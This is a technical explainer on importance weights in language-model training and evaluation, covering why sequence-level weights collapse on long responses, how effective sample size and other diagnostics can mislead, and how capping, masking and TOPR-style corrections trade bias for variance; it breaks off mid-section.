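# Importance-weight collapse over long token sequences and the reliability of alignment estimates

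## What importance weights are and where language-model work uses them

Importance sampling is a method for estimating an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. Physicists used forerunners of it in the late 1940s, and people who work with language models now use it to get more out of text they already have. Generating text with a large model and having people or software grade it takes time and money, and the graded text often comes from a different model than the one a developer wants to learn about. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by weighting each response. The weight is large if the model of interest is much more likely to write that response than the model that wrote it.

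Many questions in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, are questions about averages of this kind. Two examples are how often a model gives dangerous advice and which change to its parameters would make people prefer its answers. Both are averages over the text that the model would write. If the weights are very uneven, two or three responses may largely determine an average over thousands, which makes the estimate unreliable.

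### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and all the text so far, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, to a prompt x is therefore a product:

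π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a response the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it writes that response with probability 0.36, their product. A second model can compute its own probabilities for the same tokens by processing the finished text, without writing anything. If those probabilities are 0.6, 0.72 and 0.9, their product is about 0.39.

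In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. The behaviour policy, μ, is the model that produced the text, including its exact version and the software that ran it. The target policy, π, is the model we want to learn about or improve. A token ratio is the target policy's probability for a token divided by the behaviour policy's. If the first model above is the behaviour policy and the second is the target, the three token ratios are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.0, and their product, the sequence ratio, is 1.08. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weight each response by this ratio when they train a model on text from an earlier version of itself.

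### The identity and its two estimators

Let f(y) be any score for a response, such as a grade between 0 and 1. The average score under the target policy is the sum of π(y) f(y) over all possible responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average under the behaviour policy:

E over π of f(y) = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) × [π(y) / μ(y)] × f(y) = E over μ of w(y) f(y), where w(y) = π(y) / μ(y)

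This is the importance-sampling identity. It is exact if the behaviour policy gives some probability to every response for which π(y) f(y) is not zero (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). Weighting cannot account for responses that the behaviour policy never produces. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, but top-p sampling, a common setting, can break the condition because it discards the least likely tokens before each draw.

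The ordinary estimator applies the identity directly to N responses drawn from the behaviour policy. It multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the products and divides by N. It is unbiased, which means that its results average out to the true value over many repetitions with new samples. The self-normalised estimator divides the same sum by the total of the weights instead of by N. Statisticians first needed it for problems in which they know the probabilities only up to an unknown constant factor, because the division cancels that factor. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it weighted importance sampling, and Mahmood, van Hasselt and Sutton, in *Weighted importance sampling for off-policy learning with linear function approximation*, describe it as the most effective variant of the method.

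The two can disagree badly. Here are four responses with invented weights and scores.

| Response | Score | Weight | Weight × score | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 2.5% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.25% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 6.25% |
| D | 0.2 | 7.2 | 1.44 | 90% |
| Total | | 8.0 | 2.00 | 100% |

The plain average of the scores, which estimates how good the behaviour policy is, is 0.625. For the target policy, the ordinary estimate is 2.00 / 4 = 0.50 and the self-normalised estimate is 2.00 / 8.0 = 0.25. Both estimates depend mostly on response D. If D had scored 0.9 instead of 0.2, the ordinary estimate would have been 1.76, even though no score can exceed 1. The self-normalised estimate would have been 0.88, because it is a weighted average of the observed scores and must stay within their range. If the behaviour policy had not written D, the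 self-normalised estimate from A, B and C would have been 0.70.

A weight of 7.2 needs no dramatic disagreement between the models. A hundred tokens with a token ratio of 1.02 each multiply to about 7.2, and a hundred tokens at 0.98 multiply to about 0.13. (The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the length of the response.)

Self-normalisation introduces bias because its denominator is random. The weights average 1 in the long run, as setting every score to 1 in the identity shows, but in this sample they average 2. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The squared bias then shrinks like 1/N² while the variance shrinks only like 1/N, so the bias hardly matters in a large sample. It can be substantial in a small one, and a sample in which one response holds 90% of the weight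 behaves like a very small sample.

### Effective sample size

How small? The usual answer is the effective sample size (ESS), the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the four responses, the ESS is 8.0² / (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.5² + 7.2²) = 64 / 52.14, or about 1.23. The four graded responses therefore provide roughly as much information as one and a quarter responses sampled from the target policy. With equal weights, the ESS would be 4. The ESS always lies between 1 and N, and many papers divide it by N, making the maximum 1.

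The derivation of the formula treats the weights as fixed numbers and the scores as independent of them, with equal variance. Under these assumptions, a weighted average has the same variance as a plain average of ESS scores. The effective sample size is properly defined as N times the variance of an estimate from N direct samples of the target, divided by the variance of the self-normalised estimate. Researchers usually can't compute this ratio, so they use the formula instead. Elvira and colleagues traced the steps from the definition to the formula and found so many assumptions that they doubt it is even a reasonable approximation. The formula uses only the weights, not the scores, so it gives the same number whether one is estimating a model's average grade or its rate of a very rare failure.

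An example in Owen's lectures shows both the use of the ESS and this blind spot. Owen estimated the probability that a software project of ten steps, each of random duration, takes more than 70 days. This happened in only 2 of 10,000 plain simulations. He first simulated projects in which every step took four times as long on average, and weighted each one by the product of ten ratios. Even with only ten factors, the ESS of 10,000 simulations fell to 4.9, and a single simulation held 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four steps that determine the finishing date. With this change, 200,000 simulations gave a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000, with an ESS of about 7,470. For this question, the variance was about 1,200 times lower than plain simulation would have given, because plain simulation almost never produces a late project. The ESS, at about 4% of the sample size, does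 not reflect that gain.

### Rewards and the policy gradient

Language-model work has so far used importance weights mostly in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, and its score serves as the reward while the language model trains. In mathematics and programming, the reward can often be simpler because a program can check the answer. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 17,000 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, apart from a mild penalty for running close to the length limit.

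In both cases the goal is to raise the average reward R(y) over responses that the model itself writes. The gradient of that average, the direction in which to move the parameters, is also an average over responses. This follows because the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y):

∇ E over π of R(y) = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = E over π of R(y) ∇ log π(y)

To estimate the policy gradient, developers sample some responses, compute for each one the change in parameters that would make it more probable, multiply that change by the reward and average the results. In practice, they first subtract a baseline from the reward, often the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt, so that training makes worse-than-average responses less likely. The difference is called the advantage.

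If the responses come from a behaviour policy instead, the identity still applies, with each term weighted by w(y). A response like D would then largely determine the direction of the update. According to Huang and colleagues, as long as weights and gradients are only weakly correlated, the variance of the weighted gradient is about the variance for a single response divided by the ESS. A batch of a thousand responses with an ESS of 5 therefore gives a gradient about as noisy as one from five fresh responses.

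### Where the weights come in

Language-model work most often uses importance weights when training a model on stale responses, written by a slightly older version of the model. Developers do this because generating long responses is slow.

Preference labels raise a similar problem over a longer period. People may have compared responses from a model that has since been replaced. A developer who wants to train a newer model on their comparisons can weight each pair of responses by how likely the newer model is to produce it.

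Evaluation from logs uses a deployed model's graded responses to estimate how well a new model would do. When the logs come from agents, which take many steps and call outside tools, one weight has to cover everything the model wrote during the run.

When testers estimate rare harm, by contrast, the mismatch is deliberate. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, a tester learns very little by sampling from it directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more likely, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to the original. The altered model is a proposal, which is a behaviour policy that the tester picks because its samples are informative.

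### Where the mismatch comes from

In training, the two policies usually differ both in the software that runs them and in their parameters. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as the exact product of two factors. The first compares the training software with the generating software, both using the older parameters. The second compares the current parameters with the older ones, both run in the training software.

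The factor for older parameters reflects staleness, the number of updates between the version that generated a response and the version in training. Staleness arises whenever a trainer generates a large batch of responses and then makes several updates with it, since the later updates use text from an older version of the model. Piché and colleagues load new parameters into the generator partway through a response, so a single response comes from several versions and its early tokens are staler than its late ones. Huang and colleagues tested training with responses up to 128 updates old.

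The other factor is engine mismatch. Developers generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Computers round when they add, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and the two programs add in different orders. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an eight-billion-parameter model solving a competition problem. The generation program produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same parameters, the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break where the generated text had "that". The difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for a token was small on average, but in training runs with a smaller model the largest differences came close to 1.0, a token ratio of about 2.7 or 0.37.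 One such token multiplies the weight of the whole response by that ratio. So even responses from the newest version of the model are, strictly, samples from a different policy than the one the training program computes.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured both factors in short training runs and found that the numerical gap stayed roughly constant while the gap from staleness grew as updates accumulated. They also note that the generator may report probabilities other than the ones it sampled from, or the text may break into different tokens when the trainer reads it back. Either fault makes the computed weights wrong, regardless of their variance.

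Mixture-of-experts models make both gaps worse. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, explains that a tiny numerical difference can change which experts are chosen, separately at every layer and for every token. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a mixture-of-experts model answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through the training software. About 10% of the routers chose differently. Since each token passes through many routers, 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in a model without experts. Staleness adds to the mismatch because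 a model update can also change which experts a token goes to.

The gap is largest when the target is a completely different model, as it often is in evaluation from logs. The main worry there is coverage, meaning how often the behaviour policy produces the kind of text that the target typically produces. But Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a low ESS even when the target policy was a clone of the one that had generated the logs. Every weight should have been 1 and the ESS should have been 100% of the sample, but it was 26%. They blame unreliable probabilities, which they had obtained by feeding finished responses back through the models.

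## Why the weights collapse on long responses, and how the collapse is detected

Small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply over a response, so the weights become more uneven as responses get longer, until a few responses hold nearly all of the total weight. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy.

### From token ratios to sequence ratios

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If ρ₁ to ρ_T are the token ratios of a response with T tokens, and w is its sequence ratio, then

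log w = log ρ₁ + log ρ₂ + … + log ρ_T

Suppose for now that the terms vary independently, each with standard deviation σ. Their variances add, so log w has variance s² = Tσ². Its standard deviation, s, grows only with the square root of the length, but the weight is the exponential of log w. With s = 5, a response whose log w is one standard deviation above the mean has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of a response whose log w is one standard deviation below it.

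The effective sample size depends on the second moment of the weight, which is the average of w² under the behaviour policy. Because the weights average 1, the ESS of a very large sample, divided by the number of responses N, approaches 1 / E[w²]. A token ratio also averages 1 after any given prefix. Its variance there is the chi-squared divergence, χ², which equals the average squared ratio minus 1. Suppose that χ² is the same after every prefix. Averaging over the possible last tokens then contributes a factor of 1 + χ², whatever the earlier tokens were. The next-to-last token contributes the same factor, and so on back to the start of the response:

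E over μ of w² = (1 + χ²)^T

The effective sample size (ESS) falls exponentially with response length. Li and Liu (2025) give a bound of the same form for reinforcement learning of language models, but they use the largest divergence at any token instead of assuming the same divergence at every token.

A normal approximation makes it easy to put in numbers. The sum of many small independent terms is roughly normal, which makes w roughly lognormal. The mean of log w must then be −s²/2, since otherwise the weights would not average 1. The second moment comes to e^(s²), and the ESS is about e^(−s²) of the sample size. (For small σ, χ² is close to σ², so the two formulas agree.)

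| σ per token | Tokens | s² | Median weight | ESS / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 25 | 0.000004 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

When token ratios typically differ from 1 by about 2%, a thousand responses of 1,000 tokens are as informative as 670 fresh ones. At 10,000 tokens, they are as informative as 18. If the ratios differ from 1 by 5%, the thousand responses are as informative as about 80 fresh ones at the shorter length and provide almost no information at the longer one. The loss depends on the square of this typical deviation, σ, so raising it from 2% to 5% has the same effect as making the responses about six times longer.

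The median column shows how an average of 1 can mislead. In the last row, a typical response has a weight of about four millionths, and extremely rare responses with enormous weights bring the average up to 1. The same happens when the steps depend on one another. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved that the product of ratios shrinks towards zero like e^(−cT) with probability 1, even though its mean stays at 1. Here c measures the average difference between the policies per step, and in the lognormal approximation it is σ²/2. They also proved that the variance of the ordinary estimator grows at least exponentially in T. Their theorems assume a process that keeps returning to the same states. Text does not do this, so the results are only a guide for language models.

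The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum with one term per token. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPO* that the sequence ratio used as the response's weight multiplies every term during training. A weight of 50 therefore makes each term fifty times as large, including the terms for tokens on which the two policies agree.

### When the differences are uneven

Token differences in real text are not independent. Correctly computed token ratios are uncorrelated, because each one averages 1 whatever text came before it, but the sizes of the differences tend to cluster. For example, two models may agree almost exactly on arithmetic but differ throughout a response giving medical advice. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have s² = 1 and the other half have s² = 9. If every prompt had the average value of 5, the ESS would be 0.7% of the sample. With the mixture it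 is only 0.025%, because the prompts with s² = 9 contribute almost all of the second moment. Estimating the ESS from the average token difference over a whole batch therefore gives too high a figure.

Worse, incorrectly computed ratios can make the weights drift. If the software gets each log-ratio wrong by 0.001, always in the same direction, the error changes the weight by a factor of about 150 over 5,000 tokens and about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Self-normalisation would cancel the error if all responses had the same length, but because lengths vary, most of the weight goes to the longest or the shortest responses.

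At the other extreme, the two policies may differ at only one token. For example, the target policy might refuse a certain request half of the time, while the behaviour policy refuses it once in a thousand tries. The first token determines whether the response is a refusal, and the policies assign the same probabilities to every token after it. A refusal then has a weight of 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and any other response has a weight of about 0.5. The second moment is about 250 and the ESS is 0.4% of the sample, whether the responses are ten tokens long or ten thousand. Length matters because it gives the policies more chances to differ, and a single large difference can collapse the weights.

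### How many responses would be enough

Collecting more data reduces the variance of the average weight. The second moment suggests that reducing it to about 1 takes about N = e^(s²) responses, or 7 × 10¹⁰ when s² = 25.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that this rule greatly overestimates the number of responses needed. The required number is about e^KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target policy from the behaviour policy, or the average of log w over responses that the *target* writes. In the lognormal approximation, KL equals s²/2, so the example needs about e^12.5, or 270,000 responses. They proved that roughly this many are enough for the ordinary estimator and, in the worst case, necessary, and that much the same holds for the self-normalised estimator. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size (2016)*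 notes that the KL rule can still give a usable answer when the second moment is infinite.

The two rules differ by a factor of more than 200,000 because very rare responses inflate the variance but hardly affect an average grade. In the lognormal example, the second moment comes mostly from responses with weights near e^37.5. The target policy itself writes responses with weights that high only about three times in ten million. An estimate can therefore be good even if the sample contains none of them.

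Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with coin flips, which we can read as a two-token language. The behaviour policy picks each token with probability 0.5, and the target picks them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. For 100-token responses, their formulas give about 3,700 samples by the KL rule and 2.8 million by the second-moment rule.

The KL rule is precise only on a logarithmic scale, though. The theorem leaves open what happens in a band around KL whose width is of the order of the fluctuations in log w. With s = 5, that band runs from about 1,800 responses to 40 million. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed this gap with an exact condition: the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a response drawn from the target, divided by N, goes to zero. Their theorem concerns limits, but it offers a rough guide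 to the lognormal example. At 270,000 responses, half of the target's responses still have a weight above N. At 40 million the share is 16%, and at 6 billion it is 2%. So e^KL is better read as the sample size at which estimation starts to become possible than as the size at which it becomes accurate. Anyone able to generate and grade 270,000 responses of 10,000 tokens would do much better to sample a few hundred from the target, if they can run it.

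### Earlier encounters with the problem

Statisticians and weather forecasters encountered this collapse long before it appeared in work on language models. Kong introduced the effective sample size for importance sampling in a 1992 technical report, and Kong, Liu and Wong applied it to a missing-data problem in 1994. Their version was N / (1 + variance of w), the quantity the table approximates. According to Elvira and colleagues, Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged that they could not guarantee the approximation, but liked that it did not depend on the quantity being estimated. Elvira and colleagues looked for a published derivation of the last step, from that expression to the formula used today, and found only a blog post that one of them had written in 2010.

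Weight collapse became a prominent problem in particle filters, which track a changing system, such as the atmosphere, by simulating many possible states and weighting each by how well it fits the latest observations. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, proved that as the system gets larger, one simulated state gets practically all the weight unless the number of states grows extremely fast. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation (2017)* explains this with the same square-root law as above, with the number of observed quantities in place of the number of tokens. For N samples, the largest weight exceeds the second largest by a factor of about e^(s/√(2 log N)). With s = 5, that factor is roughly 3.8 for a thousand samples and still 2.6 for a million.

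In reinforcement learning, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named the problem in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, where the horizon is the number of steps in a run. They note that self-normalisation often reduces the variance but cannot, in general, remove its exponential growth. They also give a way to avoid this growth for some problems. Suppose the states form a ring, and one policy mostly steps clockwise while the other mostly steps anticlockwise. The product of the step ratios explodes, yet both policies visit every state equally often. To estimate the average reward, it is enough to weight each step by the ratio of how often the two policies visit its state, multiplied by the ratio for that step.

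This trick helps little with language models, because the state is the entire text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The ratio of visiting frequencies is therefore the prefix ratio, which is the product the trick was meant to avoid.

### What a sample can and cannot reveal

In practice nobody knows s², so developers have to judge the weights from their sample. Most look at the ESS. Huang and colleagues saw it fall before training collapsed, so a falling ESS can be a useful warning, but a high ESS is much less useful as evidence that the weights are reliable.

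For the two models that differ only in how often they refuse, a sample of 100 responses from the behaviour policy has a 90% chance of containing no refusals. Every weight is then about 0.5, and the ESS is a perfect 100. If the sample contains one refusal, that response has a weight of 500 and the ESS drops to 1.2. The ESS computed from the true second moment is 0.4. The sample ESS for this pair of models is therefore usually perfect and occasionally very low, and the samples with a perfect ESS are the ones that miss half of what the target policy does.

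The sample ESS fails in this way because it is itself an importance-sampling estimate, and it relies on squared weights, which are harder to estimate than the weights themselves. It also cannot fall below 1, so a batch of a thousand responses from the last row of the table would show an ESS of at least 0.1% of the batch size, when the true figure is about a hundredth of a billionth. Elvira and colleagues compared the formula with the true effective sample size when estimating the mean of a normal distribution from samples centred in the wrong place. The formula overestimated the true value in every case, and did so more the further the samples' centre was from the correct one.

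The estimated standard error cannot be relied on to detect the collapse. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, by which the estimated variance has very probably dipped below that tolerance. A small estimated variance is therefore not a sound test of convergence, because some pairs need far more samples than others. The sample sizes in the proof are astronomically large, but the problem also appears in the coin-flip example, where they used up to a million samples to estimate the average weight, which is known to be 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, but comparison with the actual error showed that it gave a false picture of convergence.

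They suggest watching the largest weight as a share of the total instead, averaged over repeated batches, and trusting the estimate only when that share is below a threshold such as 1%. In the coin-flip example, this detected that small samples were inadequate. They also tried it on a calculation by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had used weighted random walks to estimate the number of non-crossing paths between opposite corners of a 10-by-10 grid. The share was above 20% with a thousand walks and tiny with a hundred thousand. A small share is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. Their counterexample works like the refusals. One outcome is rare under the sampling distribution but makes up half of the target, and all the weights are equal until it appears.

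### Checks against a known answer

The average weight is more informative, because its true value is known to be 1. In the 100 responses without a refusal it is 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is the probability that the target gives to refusals. In general, if the sample contains no text of a certain kind, the expected average weight falls short of 1 by the probability that the target gives to that kind of text. In the last row of the table, a thousand responses would typically have an average weight of a few hundredths, a clear sign that they cover only a few per cent of what the target writes. Self-normalisation removes this evidence by dividing the weights by their average, so developers need to check the average first.

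The check gets weaker as the missing behaviour gets rarer under the target policy. Suppose the target gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time and the behaviour policy gives it once in a million tries. A sample without that answer has an average weight of about 0.99, which nobody would notice among other sources of noise, and the estimated rate of dangerous answers is zero.

Another check with a known answer is to run the whole procedure with the same model as both behaviour policy and target, as Landesberg and Narayan did with their cloned model. The ESS should then be 100%, although in reinforcement learning engine mismatch normally lowers it slightly. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the ESS on fresh responses, usually in a single training step, and compare later batches with that figure instead of with 100%. Testing an identical model can expose wrong probabilities, mismatched tokens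 and drift, but it cannot show whether the data cover a different target, since an identical model never writes anything that the behaviour policy would not.

### The shape of the tail

In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights (the top 95 in a sample of 1,000). Its shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is. The weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5, infinite variance but a finite mean if k is between 0.5 and 1, and no finite mean if k is 1 or above. In their simulations, estimates remained useful up to an estimated k of about 0.7. Above that they recommend a warning, because both the estimate and its error bar become unreliable.

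If responses have a length limit and the behaviour policy can produce all of them, their weights always have finite variance, because there are only finitely many possible responses. The fitted value of k is therefore more useful than knowing whether the variance is finite. A lognormal distribution also has finite variance, but with s = 5, the top 95 of 1,000 weights thin out about as slowly as a Pareto tail with k between 1.5 and 3, so the diagnostic would give a strong warning. It would give no warning for the sample without refusals, whose weights have no tail to fit.

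Vehtari and colleagues also recommend fitting the tail of the weight multiplied by the quantity of interest, and Elvira and colleagues propose an ESS computed from the same products. Either method helps when the question is about an unusual kind of response, as long as the sample contains some responses of that kind.

### Why treated weights look healthier

Pareto smoothing uses the same fitted curve to repair the weights, replacing the largest ones with the values expected under the curve. Truncation is cruder and lowers every weight above a cap to the cap. Both methods add some bias but reduce variance, which can make the estimate more accurate. They also tend to raise the ESS, and this increase is easy to misinterpret.

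The four responses from the earlier example had weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 7.2 and an ESS of 1.23. Capping the weights at 1 doubles the ESS to 2.5 and moves the self-normalised estimate from 0.25 to 0.42. Capping them at 0.1 makes all four weights equal, so the ESS reaches its maximum of 4 and the estimate becomes 0.625, the plain average that describes the *behaviour* policy. The higher ESS reflects a steadier estimate, but it is steadier because capping moved it towards the behaviour policy's average, not because there is more data.

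Quantargo's *pareto k diagnostic*, a copy of the documentation for the Pareto smoothing software, warns that the ESS from smoothed weights is over-optimistic when k is above 0.7. In Landesberg and Narayan's study of logged responses, a high ESS also accompanied poor rankings of the models. The extreme case occurs in particle filters, which often copy the heavily weighted states, drop the lightly weighted ones and give the resulting N states equal weights. Elvira and colleagues note that the ESS then equals N even if all N are copies of a single state.

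Averaging over a response's length hides the collapse even more completely. Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a documentation page for a framework that trains language models, lists the diagnostics the software can log, including KL, chi-squared, the ESS and the average weight. For whole responses, it uses the length-averaged ratio instead of the product, which keeps the sequence-level chi-squared on the same scale as the token-level one. For responses of 10,000 tokens with σ = 0.05, an ESS computed from length-averaged ratios would be within a millionth of 100%, while one computed from the exact sequence ratios would be about 10⁻¹¹ in the limit of a very large sample.

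## Keeping the weight of the whole response and limiting its variance

One way to deal with weight collapse is to keep the sequence ratio and limit its variance. The argument for keeping it is that the reward usually applies to the whole response, so training aims to raise the average reward over whole responses. If each response gets a single weight, the sequence ratio is the only weight that gives the correct average for any rewards. It also keeps the policy gradient estimate unbiased, as Li and Liu (2025) show.

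The estimate may still be very noisy, but Li and Liu argue that noise and bias harm training in different ways. Let g be the true gradient, ĝ the estimate and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If the average reward is a smooth function of the parameters, one update raises it in expectation by at least

η g · E[ĝ] − (L/2) η² E‖ĝ‖²

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. Bias affects the first term. If the estimate points the wrong way on average, more data and smaller steps cannot correct it. Variance increases the second term, which shrinks with a larger batch or a smaller step. On this view, developers should prefer the estimator whose main fault is variance, because they can measure variance and reduce it. Weighting each token separately is much less noisy, but according to Li and Liu its bias can grow with the square of the response's length.

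Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) came to this position after four runs crashed while training a 14-billion-parameter model to use tools. Even the runs without stale responses crashed, so the researchers suspected the mismatch between the software that generated the responses and the software that trained the model.

### Capping the weight

Truncation replaces the sequence ratio w with min(w, c), where c is the cap. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), which documents an open-source training library, gives typical caps of 2 to 10. The library treats the capped weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Differentiating the weight would add a term to the update that is not part of the policy gradient.

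The lognormal approximation shows what a cap does. Here σ is again the typical deviation of a token's log-ratio, and the cap is 8.

| σ per token | Tokens | Average capped weight | Behaviour policy's responses above the cap | Target's responses above the cap | ESS / N, uncapped | ESS / N, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.68 | 2% | 48% | 0.018 | 0.17 |
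| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 2% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.2% | 98% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.007 |

Uncapped weights average 1, but with σ = 0.05, capped weights average 0.84 at 1,000 tokens and 0.03 at 10,000. If the cap lowered every weight by the same factor, this drop would hardly matter, because the gradient would shrink without changing direction, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size.

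But the cap also changes the direction, partly because long responses lose more weight than short ones. In a batch with equal numbers of 1,000-token and 10,000-token responses and σ = 0.05, the short responses' expected share of the total weight is 50% with exact weights and 96% with capped weights. Li's documentation describes an option that divides the capped weights by their batch average. This restores the overall scale but leaves the short responses with 96% of the weight.

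Among responses of the same length, the cap reduces the influence of those that the target policy generates far more often than the behaviour policy did. At 1,000 tokens, about 2% of the sampled responses have weights above the cap, and they make up 30% of the target policy's output. Capping reduces their share of the total weight to 17%. If these responses contain a good method or a bad habit that the model has recently learned, training reinforces the method or corrects the habit too weakly.

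### Dropping responses

Masking sets any weight above the threshold to zero, which removes that response from the update. With a threshold of 8 and σ = 0.05, the average weight falls to 0.70 at 1,000 tokens and 0.02 at 10,000, so the bias is larger than with a cap at the same threshold. Li nevertheless recommends masking when the mismatch is severe and responses with very large weights are likely to be garbage. For example, if the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, that token multiplies the weight by 900. If a numerical fault caused the difference, a cap would still give the response the highest weight allowed, while a mask would remove it.

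Some masks also have a lower limit, such as one in the documentation that keeps only responses with a sequence ratio between 0.5 and 2. In the lognormal approximation with σ = 0.05, this mask would keep about 25% of 1,000-token responses and 0.5% of 10,000-token ones. Huang and colleagues found that masks on the sequence ratio could drop nearly every response, leaving almost nothing to learn from.

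Li calls the effect on long responses the "length trap". If the target policy makes every token 10% more likely, a 10-token response has a weight of about 2.6 and passes a typical threshold, but a 100-token response has a weight of about 13,780 and is masked. The model then learns mainly from short answers. This example describes responses that training has already made more likely. Most long responses have weights far below 1, so they pass an upper threshold but also have almost no influence. Li proposes masking on the length-averaged ratio instead.

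A mask can also use a criterion other than the weight. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the two policies' full probability distributions at every position in a response. If the KL divergence exceeds a threshold δ at any position, they drop the whole response, because they argue that one bad token makes all of it unreliable as evidence about the target. They divide the summed gradient by the original number of responses, so each rejection makes the update smaller. Dividing by the number of accepted responses would give each one a large influence when few are accepted. Their method accepts or rejects whole responses, but it weights each token in an accepted response by its own ratio instead of using the weight of the whole response.

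They also prove a limit on the gap between the actual change in average reward and the change the training objective predicts. For responses of 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, the classical limit is 1,677, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their best limit for an example of this size is 4.1, which is far smaller but still too large to guarantee progress in practice. The proof also requires the divergence to stay below δ after every text the models could produce. Dropping sampled responses cannot ensure this, because it does not change either policy. Li and colleagues make the same objection to masking individual tokens.

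### Treating good and bad responses differently

A cap limits large weights, but very small weights can also cause problems. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) first consider training a model on old responses without any weights. Each update lowers the log-probability of the bad responses, which has no lower limit, so the training objective can keep improving as those responses approach probability zero, and eventually the model breaks down. The sequence ratio prevents this because once a bad response is a hundred times less likely than when it was sampled, its weight is 0.01 and it hardly affects the model.

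The same property is a drawback for good responses. If a good response has become unlikely under the model, its weight is tiny and the model relearns it slowly. Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, therefore gives every response with a positive reward a weight of 1, whatever its ratio, and every response with a negative reward a weight of min(w, 1).

For good responses, using a constant weight of 1 amounts to replacing w in the objective with 1 + log w, which is never larger than w and equals it at w = 1. If no reward is negative, the new objective is therefore never higher than the true average reward, and raising it is a cautious way to raise that reward. This guarantee does not cover negative rewards, but Le Roux and colleagues prove that their objective for those has an upper limit, so the model can no longer gain endlessly by suppressing bad responses.

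The drawback is that good responses get no correction. Suppose an older model reached 95% of its right answers by guessing and 5% by sound derivation. TOPR would reinforce guessing and derivation in those proportions, even if the current model mostly derives its answers.

TOPR also changes the role of the baseline. With exact weights, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the weighted average of ∇ log π is zero. Altering the weights generally makes that average nonzero, so the baseline affects the gradient. If rewards are +1 and −1, a baseline of b multiplies the influence of good responses by 1 − b and that of bad ones by 1 + b. With equal numbers of each and b = 0.8, the good responses effectively make up 10% of the data. Le Roux and colleagues use the baseline to set this balance deliberately. In the other methods that alter the weights,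 the baseline can shift the gradient unintentionally.

### A smooth function of the weight

Shen and colleagues replace the cap with a smooth curve, which they derive from an optimisation problem. Suppose a method multiplies each response's gradient by some function φ(w) instead of w. Apart from a constant factor, the result is an average over a different distribution of responses, Q:

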